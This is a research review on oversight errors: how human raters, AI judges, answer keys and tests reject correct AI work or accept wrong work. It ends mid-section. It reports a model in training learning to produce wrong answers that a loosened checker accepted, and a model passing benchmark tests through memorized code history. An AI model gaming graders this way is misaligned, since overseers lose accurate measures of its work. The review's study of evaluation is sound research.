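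It does not follow that sceptics are the best people to check a good model. Of the seven suggestions that counted towards the results, four were wrong, and so many errors favour anyone who is inclined to object. Suppose, with invented figures, that sceptics catch 6 percentage points more of the wrong suggestions but reject 4 points more of the right ones. When four suggestions in seven are wrong, their accuracy is higher by

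(4/7 × 6) − (3/7 × 4) ≈ 1.7 points

If only 5% of the suggestions were wrong, the same sceptics would be less accurate by

(0.95 × 4) − (0.05 × 6) = 3.5 points

The study also does not prove that scepticism itself made people more accurate. Sceptics may differ from enthusiasts in other ways, such as how carefully they read, although the pattern remained after Beck and colleagues adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent.

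Distrust might also grow as reviewers see an AI make mistakes. Beck and colleagues cite earlier research in which people turned against an algorithm after seeing it err, even though it outperformed humans overall. To test something similar, they made the first three suggestions wrong for half of the workers and right for the rest. This had almost no effect on later judgements. Workers who started with three errors raised slightly more false alarms, but the difference could be due to chance. Some of them may not have noticed the errors.

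An experiment with teachers found the opposite of what we would expect from distrust. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked education experts to review student work with a deliberately wrong score, attributed to either an AI or a human. According to Silicon Canals, 1,339 Greek teachers took part, and the recommended mark was always five. That was too harsh in one version, where the student had answered four of five questions correctly and deserved an eight, and too generous in the other, where the student had answered one correctly and deserved a two.

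The researchers measured how far each teacher's mark was from the fair one. The Educator's *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers* reports that when the recommended mark was too harsh, this gap was 22% larger if the recommendation was labelled as AI-generated. When the recommended mark was too generous, the label made no significant difference. The teachers therefore corrected harsh marks less when they were attributed to AI than when they were attributed to a colleague. Dolan's *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (2026) reports that they did this despite saying they distrusted AI.

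Every recommended mark in this experiment was wrong, so it measured only missed errors. It cannot show whether teachers would reject a correct mark more often if they thought an AI had given it. Still, if teachers generally tended to reject AI marks, the AI label should have brought them closer to the fair mark. When the recommended mark was harsh, the label moved them further from it.

This result is compatible with that of Beck and colleagues, who compared people with different attitudes to the same AI, whereas the teacher experiment compared how similar people responded to different labels. A sceptical teacher may correct an AI more than an enthusiastic teacher does, and still correct it less than they would correct a colleague. Distrust has the weakest evidence of the three causes as a general explanation for harmful corrections. It helps explain which reviewers object most, but reviewers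 as a group seem at least as likely to trust an AI too much as too little.

### How the form of a review changes both errors

A reviewer's verdict also depends on how much work it takes to object and on what the screen shows. Beck and colleagues required some workers to type in the right figure whenever they rejected the AI's, while others only had to click "incorrect". Those who had to supply a figure rejected fewer suggestions overall, so they rejected fewer correct figures but missed more errors, as one would expect if the extra work made people reluctant to object. Looking for the right figure may also have shown some workers that the AI was correct, but that would not explain the additional missed errors.

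Workers who had to replace the suggestions they flagged as wrong were slightly more accurate than those who did not, at 68% against 66%. Since the task contained more wrong suggestions than right ones, the false-alarm rate must have fallen by more than the missed-error rate rose. The difference in accuracy disappeared when Beck and colleagues adjusted for the workers' characteristics and time on task. Requiring a replacement would probably look better with an AI that is usually right, unless a missed error could do serious damage. They suggest having different people flag errors and correct them, so that flagging an error does not create more work for the person who does it.

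#### Suggested answers

Shi and colleagues tested two kinds of AI assistance. In the first, Sonnet gave up to three candidate answers in random order, each with a short reason. In the second, Gemini split the question into steps, answered the steps where its repeated attempts mostly agreed, and left the rest to the rater. Each question again had a committee of three raters.

Both kinds of assistance made committees more accurate when the model was right, by 7.3 points with Sonnet's suggestions and 11.5 points with Gemini's steps. When the model was wrong, the committees' accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% with Sonnet and from 36.2% to 21.8% with Gemini. The table converts these results into rates of harmful correction and repair, assuming the committee's answer always replaces the model's. The last column gives *c*/(*c* + *h*), the model accuracy above which always replacing the model's answer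 does more harm than good.

| Committee | Right answers spoiled (*h*) | Wrong answers repaired (*c*) | Replacement stops paying above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unassisted, compared with Sonnet | 24% | 37% | 61% |
| With Sonnet's suggestions | 16% | 21% | 56% |
| Unassisted, compared with Gemini | 22% | 36% | 62% |
| With Gemini's steps | 11% | 22% | 67% |

Sonnet's suggestions would have prevented about a third of the harmful corrections, but they also prevented so many useful ones that the threshold fell. Gemini's steps halved the harmful corrections and raised the threshold slightly. Gemini was right on about 63% of the questions, so the higher threshold would have made replacing its answers slightly useful instead of slightly harmful. The gains and losses mostly cancelled out, so overall committee accuracy changed little, from 62.5% without help to 61.7% with Sonnet's suggestions and 64.5%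 with Gemini's steps.

When Sonnet preferred a wrong candidate but another candidate was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time on the deception test and 16% on the test of user preferences. They could not see which candidate Sonnet preferred, so they seem to have found the same wrong answer convincing. Gemini often left people little to do. On the cultural knowledge test, it filled in 96% of the steps, and in most sessions it left none blank.

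For household robot tasks that spelled out the objects and actions, committees with AI assistance were more accurate on safe tasks but less accurate on unsafe ones. Unassisted committees correctly refused 89.7% of the unsafe tasks, compared with 81.2% with Sonnet's suggestions and 84.9% with Gemini's steps.

An AI assistant can also cause a false alarm by misjudging a correct output. In one case, an AI trading agent honestly told its manager that it had received insider tips and had considered them. Three unassisted raters correctly judged the report honest. One of Sonnet's suggestions to the assisted raters was that the agent was trying to obscure its reasons. All three of them called the report deceptive, though they were less confident overall (50%, 25% and 50%) than the unassisted raters (75%, 75% and 50%).

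The figures need some caution because different people took part in the different conditions, and Shi and colleagues could not establish that the assignment was random. On two tests, the assistants also had no web search, while the models whose answers served as the comparison did. Sonnet's suggestions lowered committee accuracy on the factual questions by 26 points, and much of that drop may reflect the missing search tool.

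#### Arguments and evidence without a verdict

People may be less inclined to follow a wrong model if they have seen the case for both sides. In their GPT-3.5 experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave half of the participants an argument for each answer before the conversation. These participants moved less towards the model's answer and were more accurate when it was wrong. They scored 73% overall, compared with 69% for the others, but the main statistical test did not show a clear benefit.

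In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tried removing the verdict altogether. They asked online raters to judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. An AI fact-checker had already searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about the claims and reached a verdict. Ten groups of raters saw different parts of this work, or none of it. The main comparison used the 280 sentences on which the fact-checker was least confident, and it was right on only about 60% of them.

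Raters who saw the evidence, reasoning and verdict were right 86% of the time when the fact-checker was right, but did significantly worse than unassisted raters when it was wrong. Raters who saw only search results and quotations avoided this problem. A quotation can still be useful when an AI has drawn the wrong conclusion from it. These raters scored 79.3% when the fact-checker was right, compared with 71.3% without assistance, and 64.0% when it was wrong, compared with 61.5%, so the evidence did no detectable harm.

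Seeing two complete fact-checks that argued for opposite verdicts neither helped nor harmed raters. This display was similar to Recchia and colleagues' paired arguments. Jain and colleagues suspect that raters may have ignored the fact-checks.

People sometimes disagreed with a correct fact-checker under every display. When the screen showed the fact-checker's correct verdict and reasoning, raters still gave a wrong answer 14% of the time. Some of these answers were not real disagreements, because the researchers also counted "can't confidently assess" as wrong. But the figure suggests that a reviewer can read a right answer and the reasons for it and still reject it.

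The advantage of showing only evidence did not last. In a later round with the same pool of raters, unassisted accuracy on the full set of 1,918 sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, probably because of practice. On the difficult sentences, evidence alone no longer significantly improved accuracy, and the fullest display now reduced it. More skilled raters presumably had less to learn from the fact-checker but could still adopt its mistakes. This is an interpretation, because the researchers compared rounds held at different times and did not randomly give some raters more practice.

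#### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Another common proposal is to make reviewers form their own view before they see the AI's answer, so that the answer cannot influence it. This is a form of "cognitive forcing", or designing a task so that people have to think before accepting advice. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes a randomised trial, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026, in which 48 physicians classified heart sounds with help from an AI. As the researchers lowered the AI's accuracy in steps from 90% to 60%, 50% and finally 0%, the physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%.

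The first of these figures suggests that the physicians rejected a substantial number of right answers. If they scored 81% while the AI was right 90% of the time, they would have done better by copying it. Using the earlier formula for accuracy after review,

0.81 = 0.90 × (1 − *h*) + 0.10 × *c*

The physicians' *h* was 10% if they corrected none of the AI's errors and about 21% if they corrected all of them. They therefore replaced at least one in ten of its right answers with wrong ones, although the AI was performing well.

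In the last block, the physicians had the opposite problem: they did not reliably overrule the AI, even though it was always wrong and the researchers had deliberately mismatched the sound and visual cues. Only 12.5% mentioned without prompting that the system had got worse, and only 37.5% said so when asked directly.

Judging first did not improve performance. In the last block, physicians who formed their own view before seeing the AI's answer were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The mismatched cues may have misled those who judged first, and a wrong AI answer could then have confirmed their mistake. With only 48 physicians split between groups, much of the 13-point gap could also be due to chance. The AI was always wrong in that block, so the gap can't be used to tell whether judging first makes physicians more likely to change correct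 answers to wrong ones. The earlier blocks, where the AI was sometimes right, could show that effect.

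## Style and the choice of a wrong answer in paired comparisons

A rater who compares two answers can produce a flipped label by picking a wrong answer that reads better than the correct one, even if they never edit the correct answer or call it wrong. A reward model trained on many such labels can learn to reward the style of the preferred answers.

Paired comparisons make it easy for style to lead raters to the wrong answer, because raters must express their whole judgment of two texts in a single click. They can see length and fluency immediately, but they have to look up a date to check it. A count of wrong choices does not prove that style misled the raters, since they may have overlooked the errors. To separate these explanations, researchers change the facts in an answer and keep its style, or change the style and check the facts separately.

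### Planted errors in similar answers

In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, for two answers of five or eight sentences to each of 100 factual prompts. They then put one to three errors, such as a wrong name, number or date, into one answer of each pair, tried to keep its style the same, and corrected any obvious mistakes they noticed in the other answer. In a pair about the Leaning Tower of Pisa, one answer gives the tower eight storeys and the other gives it nine.

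Three non-expert annotators compared every pair. They called 18% of the comparisons ties, and in the rest they chose the answer without planted errors 76.8% of the time on average. Out of 300 judgements, that is about 54 ties, 189 choices of the better answer and 57 choices of the worse one, or 19% of all judgements.

Because the two answers were similar in style, the 57 wrong choices mostly show how often raters overlook errors, and are only weak evidence of how often good writing outweighs an error that a rater has seen. If the annotators chose correctly whenever they spotted a planted error and guessed when they didn't, they spotted errors in only about 54% of the comparisons they did not call ties. Some of the 57 choices may have been defensible, since the answer they rejected could contain errors that the researchers missed.

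If the form had not allowed ties, the annotators would have had to pick a winner in the other 54 cases. Tossing a coin each time would have added 27 wrong labels, raising the share of flipped labels from 23% (57 of 246) to 28% (84 of 300). The increase would be smaller if unsure annotators guess better than chance. It could be larger if the answers differ in style, because an annotator who sees no factual difference can judge only by style.

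Weak preferences are also unstable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same answer again 73.9% of the time when they had first called it "much better", but only 58.6% of the time when they had called it "slightly better". These were personal preferences, so a change of mind was not necessarily a mistake, but the lower figure suggests that forced choices between near-equal answers carry little information.

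A forced choice would still make raters easier to compare, because allowing ties can give equally knowledgeable raters different scores. Suppose two raters each know the right answer to 60 of 100 comparisons. One guesses the rest and scores about 80%, while the other calls the rest ties and scores 100% once ties are excluded.

Ties were even more common in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), where people judged 39 of 96 pairs of conversations equally good. In the other 57, their preference matched an AI judge's correctness score 41 times (72%). That is close to the 77% in the planted-error experiment, although some of the 16 disagreements may have been the AI judge's mistakes.

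### Length and polish

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) varied the length, language quality and factual accuracy of answers in one experiment. They had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in twelve ways, and edited the results by hand where GPT-4 had not followed instructions. Some answers were correct, while others contained factual errors, spelling mistakes or bad grammar. Each kind had a version of about 100 words and another of about 50. The major factual errors were obvious. For example, one answer about coping with stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga.

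The raters were 377 crowd workers and 20 people with at least a master's degree, whom Wu and Aji call experts. From their choices, Wu and Aji calculated Elo ratings, a system borrowed from chess. If two kinds of answer have ratings *R*<sub>A</sub> and *R*<sub>B</sub>, the expected score of A against B is

1 / (1 + 10^((*R*<sub>B</sub> − *R*<sub>A</sub>)/400))

where a tie counts as half a win. A lead of 100 points corresponds to a score of about 64%.

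| Kind of answer | Crowd workers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 |
| Several minor factual errors, about 100 words | 1032 | 1024 |
| Several major factual errors, about 100 words | 1025 | 892 |
| Grammatical errors but correct facts, about 100 words | 1015 | 1108 |

Among crowd workers, halving the length of a correct answer lowered its rating by 121 Elo points, while adding several major factual errors lowered it by only 66. By the Elo formula, they would prefer a long answer with major errors to a short correct one about 58% of the time. Experts also marked down short answers (by 133 points), but they marked down major errors about twice as much (by 270 points), so they would prefer the short correct answer about 69% of the time.

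Careless clicking would pull all the ratings towards the starting value of 1000, which may be why the crowd workers' ratings are so close together. But carelessness alone would not make length affect the ratings more than truth does. When Wu and Aji asked crowd workers to judge accuracy, helpfulness and language separately, the results did not improve significantly. Perhaps many workers were not checking the facts, in which case a separate accuracy rating would not help. The expert ratings are less precise, because the experts judged only 200 of the 5,280 comparisons.

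A difference in length can also be a difference in content, since a 100-word answer can contain more useful advice than a 50-word one. Wu and Aji note that the requested criteria included the level of detail. A cleaner test would pad an answer with words that add no information.

There is less evidence about formatting. In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026), participants rating annotations sentence by sentence agreed about equally with a human's and an AI's. Asked which they preferred overall, 43.9% chose the AI's and 23.4% the human's. The study suggests that clearer structure and formatting may explain the gap, but it did not vary formatting separately. Showing people the same words with and without headings or bullet points would test this directly.

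### Assertive tone

A confident tone can change how many errors people think an answer contains. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had five language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. They gave the models hidden instructions to sound authoritative in some cases and cautious and uncertain in others. Crowd workers, who had been told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, then marked errors in the answers. The researchers carefully checked 300 of the answers themselves to estimate the true error rates.

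| Hidden instruction | Answers with factual errors, according to crowd workers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Sound cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |

Crowd workers reported factual errors three times as often in cautious answers as in assertive ones, whereas the researchers found errors about half as often in the cautious answers. A correct answer with an honest "probably" in it could therefore lose to a wrong one that sounds certain.

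The researchers checked only about 60 answers for each instruction, so the difference between their 24.6% and 12.5% could be due to chance. The cautious answers were also shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. The researchers were not neutral judges, since they were testing their own hypothesis. But the crowd workers' failure to notice errors in assertive answers is too large to attribute to a small sample. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) likewise reports that evaluators recognised fewer errors as answers became more plausible and fluent.

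The table leaves out refusals to answer, which the cautious instruction made far more common (24%, up from 3.5%).

In another part of the experiment, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowd workers an answer that the model had written to a different prompt. The workers rightly called these answers irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in them, even though changing the prompt does not affect whether an answer is true or contradicts itself. The workers seem to have decided that the answers were bad and then reported other faults that were not there.

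Other crowd workers rated the answers' overall quality from 1 to 5. Factual errors lowered these ratings much less than refusals did. Quality ratings rose with assertiveness (correlation 0.68), but tone may not have caused the higher ratings, since better answers may also sound more confident.

### Agreement with the user

Raters may also favour answers that tell users what they want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) looked for this in 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences published by Anthropic. GPT-4 labelled how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's views. A statistical model estimated how much each feature affected the raters' choices when the others stayed the same. Agreement with the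 user was consistently among the strongest predictors. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful answers.

Sharma and colleagues then tested raters directly, with 266 common or invented misconceptions. In each case a user stated the misconception and asked for comments. One answer explained why the user was wrong, and the other agreed. To make the agreeing answer persuasive, the researchers generated 4,096 drafts and kept the one that scored highest with a model trained on preferences. Five crowd workers compared each pair without internet access.

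The crowd workers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. Flattery probably doesn't explain their wrong choices, because they were judging someone else's conversation. They may have shared the misconception or found the argument for it convincing. The experiment was deliberately difficult, with highly persuasive wrong answers and no way to look anything up, so it is weak evidence of how often raters prefer wrong answers in ordinary work.

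Agreeing with the user is often correct, however. If a user says that water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain, the better answer agrees. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore had an AI grader assess both whether each user's claim was valid and how far each answer agreed with it. They applied this to HH-RLHF and two other datasets: Chatbot Arena, which collects votes from people comparing answers to their own questions, and Community Alignment, which collects choices from annotators in five countries.

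The preferred answer was more often the more agreeable of the two than the less agreeable, by 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. Ties in agreeableness were the most common result in all three datasets. For valid factual claims, where agreement is correct, the gaps were 14.5, 14.2 and 4.1 points. Some of the apparent preference for agreement is therefore a preference for correct answers. The 2023 analysis included truthfulness among its features to try to account for this, but it relied on GPT-4 to judge what was true.

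Even when the grader called a user's moral or interpersonal claim invalid, Chatbot Arena voters favoured agreement by 23.4 points. The gap was 3.4 points in HH-RLHF, and Community Alignment raters favoured disagreement by 2.3 points. The preference for agreement may be stronger in Chatbot Arena because voters there were often judging replies to their own opinions. But the datasets also differ in their questions, models and instructions, so this comparison cannot isolate the cause.

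### Expert raters and newer models

Wu and Aji's results suggest that better-qualified raters are harder to mislead. But clinicians also often preferred answers for reasons other than safety and accuracy. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 26,804 comparisons of answers from 13 models, including GPT-5, by more than 736 clinicians. The clinicians chose the better of two answers without knowing which models had written them. They also scored answers from −2 to +2 on qualities such as harmlessness and accuracy, where a negative score meant a clinically significant problem.

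Differences in length, clarity and completeness predicted the clinicians' choices slightly better than differences in harmlessness and accuracy did. The clinicians' most preferred model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, received a negative score for harmlessness in 18.0% of ratings. Llama 3.3 70B, which ranked second to last in preference among the models listed, received one in 6.8%. But the models did not all answer the same questions, so these percentages are not a fair test of which is safer.

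Elhassan and colleagues call length, clarity and completeness "surface" features, which understates their importance. An answer that doesn't say when to go to hospital is incomplete in a way that can injure someone. A clinician who prefers the more complete answer may be making a medical judgement. The finding would be more worrying if length alone had predicted the choices as accurately as safety did.

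The strongest evidence for overall preferences comes from a study of lawyers. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used prompts to make Claude Opus 4.6 produce work of three intended quality levels for each of 30 legal tasks. Practising attorneys compared some outputs in pairs and scored others against detailed checklists. Paired comparisons favoured the output of higher intended quality 66.9% of the time, against 54.2% for checklist scores. They also took less than half as long as the checklist scoring.

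Individual comparisons were still often wrong by this standard, but combining them produced a ranking with an average correlation of 0.91 with the intended order, compared with 0.15 for the checklists. This is what one would expect if many of the lawyers' mistakes were random and cancelled out. A shared preference for confident answers would not cancel out.

The result shows that replacing an overall preference with a checklist can discard expertise, especially when the checklist omits something experienced people notice. It does not show that lawyers notice factual errors hidden in good prose, because Yang and colleagues varied overall quality and did not plant errors in otherwise equal answers. Better presentation may therefore have helped the lawyers recognise the intended order.

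### When a preference for style is a mistake

Grammar correction is a useful test case because improving the wording is part of the job. In *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone*, Ryu, Jo and colleagues (2026) compared corrections that change as little as possible with full rewrites. Four people judged 100 pairs of corrections. When a pair contained a rewrite and a smaller correction, and at least three people agreed, they preferred the rewrite 83.3% of the time. The published percentages imply that this was 10 of 12 pairs, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 95%.

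A larger existing set of human judgements, which ranks 14 sources of corrections, most of them automatic systems, supports the same conclusion. A human's fluent rewrites came first, GPT-3.5 second and a human's minimal corrections fifth. ERRANT, an older automatic measure that compares edits with a reference correction, ranked the fluent rewrites last. A sentence can have many good corrections, and ERRANT penalises those that differ from its reference, so using its ranking as the standard would make the human judges seem to have a severe style bias.

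Suppose a learner writes, "This medicine may helps some patients." The minimal correction changes "helps" to "help". The rewrite "Some patients may benefit from this medicine" is equally accurate, so a rater who prefers it has made no mistake. "This medicine is an effective treatment" states a possibility as a fact, so a rater who prefers it because it sounds more natural has chosen a wrong correction.

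The preferences that Ryu and colleagues used to train their automatic scorer show how easily raters could overlook the difference. They kept 2,400 pairs of corrections for which three AI judges agreed on the better one. The winner was more fluent in 2,179 pairs and more grammatical in 2,367, but more faithful to the original meaning in only 1,264 (53%). The judges had to pick a winner on every quality, even when the two corrections were almost equal, so many of the other 1,136 winners may have changed the meaning only trivially. Others may have changed it seriously, which an overall preference would not show.

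Which correction is right also depends on the purpose given in the instructions. Someone polishing a business letter may reasonably want a rewrite. A language teacher may want the smallest correction, because it shows the learner what was wrong, and could object to a rewrite even if it preserves the meaning.

One way to tell a rater's mistake from a legitimate preference is to point out the error in the chosen answer and let the rater choose again. If Findeis and colleagues had shown their annotators the planted errors, those who switched answers would have been admitting that their first choice was a mistake. Someone who kept an answer with a wrong construction date might reasonably say that it explained the architecture better, but keeping a clear medical answer that gives the wrong dose would be much harder to defend.

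By this test, the raters in Hosking and colleagues' experiment who missed errors in assertive answers made real mistakes. They reported fewer errors than there were, so they were not knowingly accepting inaccuracy in exchange for a confident tone. Preferring the AI's annotations of ableist language is easier to justify, since the participants agreed with both sets about equally and lost little by choosing the clearer one. Taste also differs legitimately between people. In *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation* (2025), raters agreed more about which text answered the prompt better than about which matched a given writing style.

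Raters can also point out that they followed instructions. Hosking and colleagues told the people rating overall quality to use whatever criteria they thought important and to consider how happy they would be with each answer, so they were free to give a clear, confident answer a high rating. The fault lies with a developer who later treats that rating as a measure of factual accuracy. Clarity also has practical value, because a reader who misunderstands a correct explanation can end up as misinformed as one who reads a wrong one.

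Instructions can specify how much style should count. In *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026), annotators had to judge correctness first, and could consider length, fluency, politeness and formatting only if the answers were otherwise tied. They could also call a tie or say that both answers were bad. They saw a reference answer, so they did not have to find every error themselves. Without a reference answer, telling raters to put correctness first may not help much. The crowd workers in Hosking and colleagues' experiment missed most factual errors even though they were told to look facts up.

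Elhassan and colleagues go further and reverse a clinician's preference if the clinician scored the rejected answer higher for harmlessness or accuracy. This catches cases where good presentation outweighed a problem the clinician had noticed, but not cases where the clinician missed the problem. When one answer is scored as safer and the other as more accurate, the rule always reverses the choice, because whichever answer the clinician prefers, the other has the higher score on one of the two qualities. A rule based on the size and seriousness of each difference would avoid this, but someone would have to decide how much inaccuracy a gain in safety is worth.

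## AI judges, tests and answer keys that reject correct work

Automated overseers also reject correct work, so replacing human raters with them does not eliminate the problem. Researchers usually call these errors "false negatives". AI judges make them, and so do programs that only compare a model's final answer with an answer key, even though tone and length have no effect on such programs.

### Right answers in the wrong form

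When developers train a model on mathematics problems, a program usually grades the answers. It extracts the model's final answer and applies hand-written rules to decide whether it equals the one in the answer key. The rules cannot cover every way of writing an answer. For example, a program may treat "3 hours" and "180 minutes" as different (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025, *From Accuracy to Robustness*).

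One study tested three popular checking programs on answers from a DeepSeek model. It used OpenAI's GPT-4o to determine which answers were right, and GPT-4o agreed closely with human graders on a sample of 1,000. More than 99% of the answers that the programs accepted were right. But the programs rejected 14% of right answers on average and 22% on one difficult set of problems. One program rejected 53% of right answers to general science questions. The programs rejected a larger share of right answers from stronger models, because those models solve harder problems, whose answers are harder to match by rule.

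*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a rate that looks much higher. The researchers collected 226,000 answers that a checking program had rejected, and two AI models agreed that 38.5% were right. The researchers read 200 of the answers that both models had judged right and found only one wrong. Ordinary language in the answer or the key caused the most mistaken rejections, followed by formatting, such as a missing space, and notation, such as an interval written as an inequality.

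The 38.5% is a share of rejections, so it depends on how often the model is right. Suppose a model gets 817 of 1,000 problems right, and the program rejects 14% of the correct answers and all 183 wrong ones. Then 114 of its 297 rejections are mistaken, which is also 38%. The two results are therefore compatible, although they come from different problems.

Both teams then trained models with a method that has the model answer each question several times and rewards the answers that score above the group's average. If the program rejects every answer, the scores are all equal and the model learns nothing from that question. In one of Xu and colleagues' comparisons, the program rejected every answer to 50% of the questions, compared with 35% for AI graders.

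Their remedy, TinyV, is a small AI model that rechecks every answer the program rejects. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with TinyV averaged 54.5% on four tests, compared with 51.8% for one trained with the program alone. Nearly all the gain came from a test the researchers built from questions with hard-to-check answers, where the score rose from 58.6% to 68.7%. The average on the other three tests rose by only 0.2 points, but the original program graded those tests and may have hidden some improvement by again rejecting correct answers.

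Huang and colleagues also added an AI second opinion, which raised their model's average score from 55.0% to 57.3%. When they fine-tuned the second-opinion model to recognise more right answers, it recovered 62% of those the program had missed, up from 49%. But the fine-tuning also made it easier to exploit. The model in training learned to write things that the new checker accepted even though they were wrong, and its best average was only 55.6%.

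### Wrong answer keys

If the answer key is wrong, every correct answer to that question is marked wrong. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions that developers use to compare leading models. Experts assisted by AI approved 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143, and could not determine whether the remaining 689 were sound.

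Some revised questions had a correct answer key but a flawed explanation. But where the question or the answer was wrong, correcting it raised the average accuracy of eight models by 30 to 40 points.

The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that the company FutureHouse found published research contradicting about 29% of the answers in those two subjects. The exam's original reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question. An update to *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* reports that Scale AI, one of the exam's creators, later did its own check and put the error rate at 18%. Even at that rate, a model that answered every question correctly would score no more than about 82%.

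A set of questions chosen because models fail them will also include questions with wrong answer keys, because a model that answers one of these correctly is marked wrong. Suppose 50 of 1,000 candidate questions have wrong keys, and a model solves 80% of the other 950. It will be marked wrong on 240 questions, and the key is wrong in 21% of them. If a better model solves 95% of the 950, it will be marked wrong on only about 98 questions, and the key is wrong in about half of them.

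### Tests that reject working code

Software tests can serve as an answer key. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, each describing a problem in a real program, and grades the model's repairs with tests the model cannot see. The tests come from the original human repair, so they may require details missing from the description.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes two coding tasks whose tests can reject correct work. The first task is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description does not name, so a working solution that uses a different name fails immediately. In the second task, the description covers one fault, but the tests cover three.

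OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, the ones that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138. Tests required a particular implementation in 35.5% of the audited tasks and checked for behaviour that the description did not specify in 18.8%. The 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked tasks that o3 often failed. The 82 flawed tasks make up 16% of the 500, and the 362 unaudited tasks may contain more.

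Models can also pass these tests by using memorized information. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required an option called `edit_only`, and the model mentioned that option, which appears in the program's published history, in its reasoning.

*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) used two AI judges to check all 500 coding tasks, and they flagged 23% as having tests that were too strict. The 30 best coding systems solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others. To find out whether repairs that failed the flagged tests were really wrong, Aggarwal and Hu had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen those tests, then reran 2,186 of the failed repairs. This time 61% passed, though some of these may still be wrong, because looser tests also accept more bad code. When Claude loosened tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of failed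 repairs passed.

Some tests pass only if the code contains a mistake. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes a program in which "is not one of" originally did the same thing as "is one of". The programmers later fixed the bug, but the benchmark had copied the old tests, so a correct repair fails them.

#### How often tests reject right code

The company Datacurve estimated how often the tests in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, misjudged code repairs. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that the tests rejected 24% of correct repairs and accepted wrong ones 8.5% of the time. The figures for DeepSWE, Datacurve's own benchmark, were 1.1% and 0.3%. An AI judge decided which repairs were correct, and Datacurve has an interest in the result.

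*TestJack* (2026) audited DeepSWE and found that 1,240 of 2,848 passing solutions (43.5%) broke the task's requirements. Another 3,388 solutions had failed the tests. Even if all of those were wrong, the tests accepted 1,240 of 4,628 wrong solutions, or 27%. That is hard to reconcile with the other audit's 0.3% unless the two audits interpreted the requirements very differently. A strict auditor can also reject correct solutions, so neither figure is a safe estimate.

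People who build automatic checks may not notice when the checks reject good work. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports 28 defects in the researchers' own checks, 24 of which rejected correct work. The researchers had first blamed the model in all but one of the 28 cases.

#### Training on corrected tests

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, audited SWE-Gym, a set of training tasks. Two AI systems looked for tests that might reject a correct repair, wrote such a repair, and ran the tests on it. This exposed overly strict tests in 55% of 2,001 tasks. In their sample of original training tasks, tests were too strict in 74% of the tasks a small model never solved and 20% of those it sometimes solved.

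They then trained the small model on either 512 original tasks or 512 audited ones of matching difficulty. The model trained on audited tasks scored 2.4 points higher on SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 points higher on SWE-Bench Pro. Just replacing the tasks that the model never solved brought no such gain, because it had learned almost nothing from them. The flawed tasks that it sometimes solved did more damage, because they rewarded repairs that happened to match an arbitrary detail.

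The tests also missed many errors, since at least 26% of the repairs that passed were wrong. Zhang and colleagues added tests that caught about a quarter of these wrong repairs, but this made no detectable difference to the trained model. Correcting the false alarms helped more in this experiment, although the added tests still missed most of the wrong repairs.

### AI judges that abandon correct verdicts

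AI judges can recognise a right answer in an unfamiliar form and assess work that has no answer key. But a misleading remark can change their verdict, even when they can inspect the evidence. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) gave four AI judges records of other agents' work, along with tools for running code, querying databases and reading files. Separate automatic checks established whether the agents had succeeded.

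Each judge assessed the work first without a hint, then again with a note claiming that an expert had confidently reached the opposite verdict. The table shows how often the note overturned a correct verdict.

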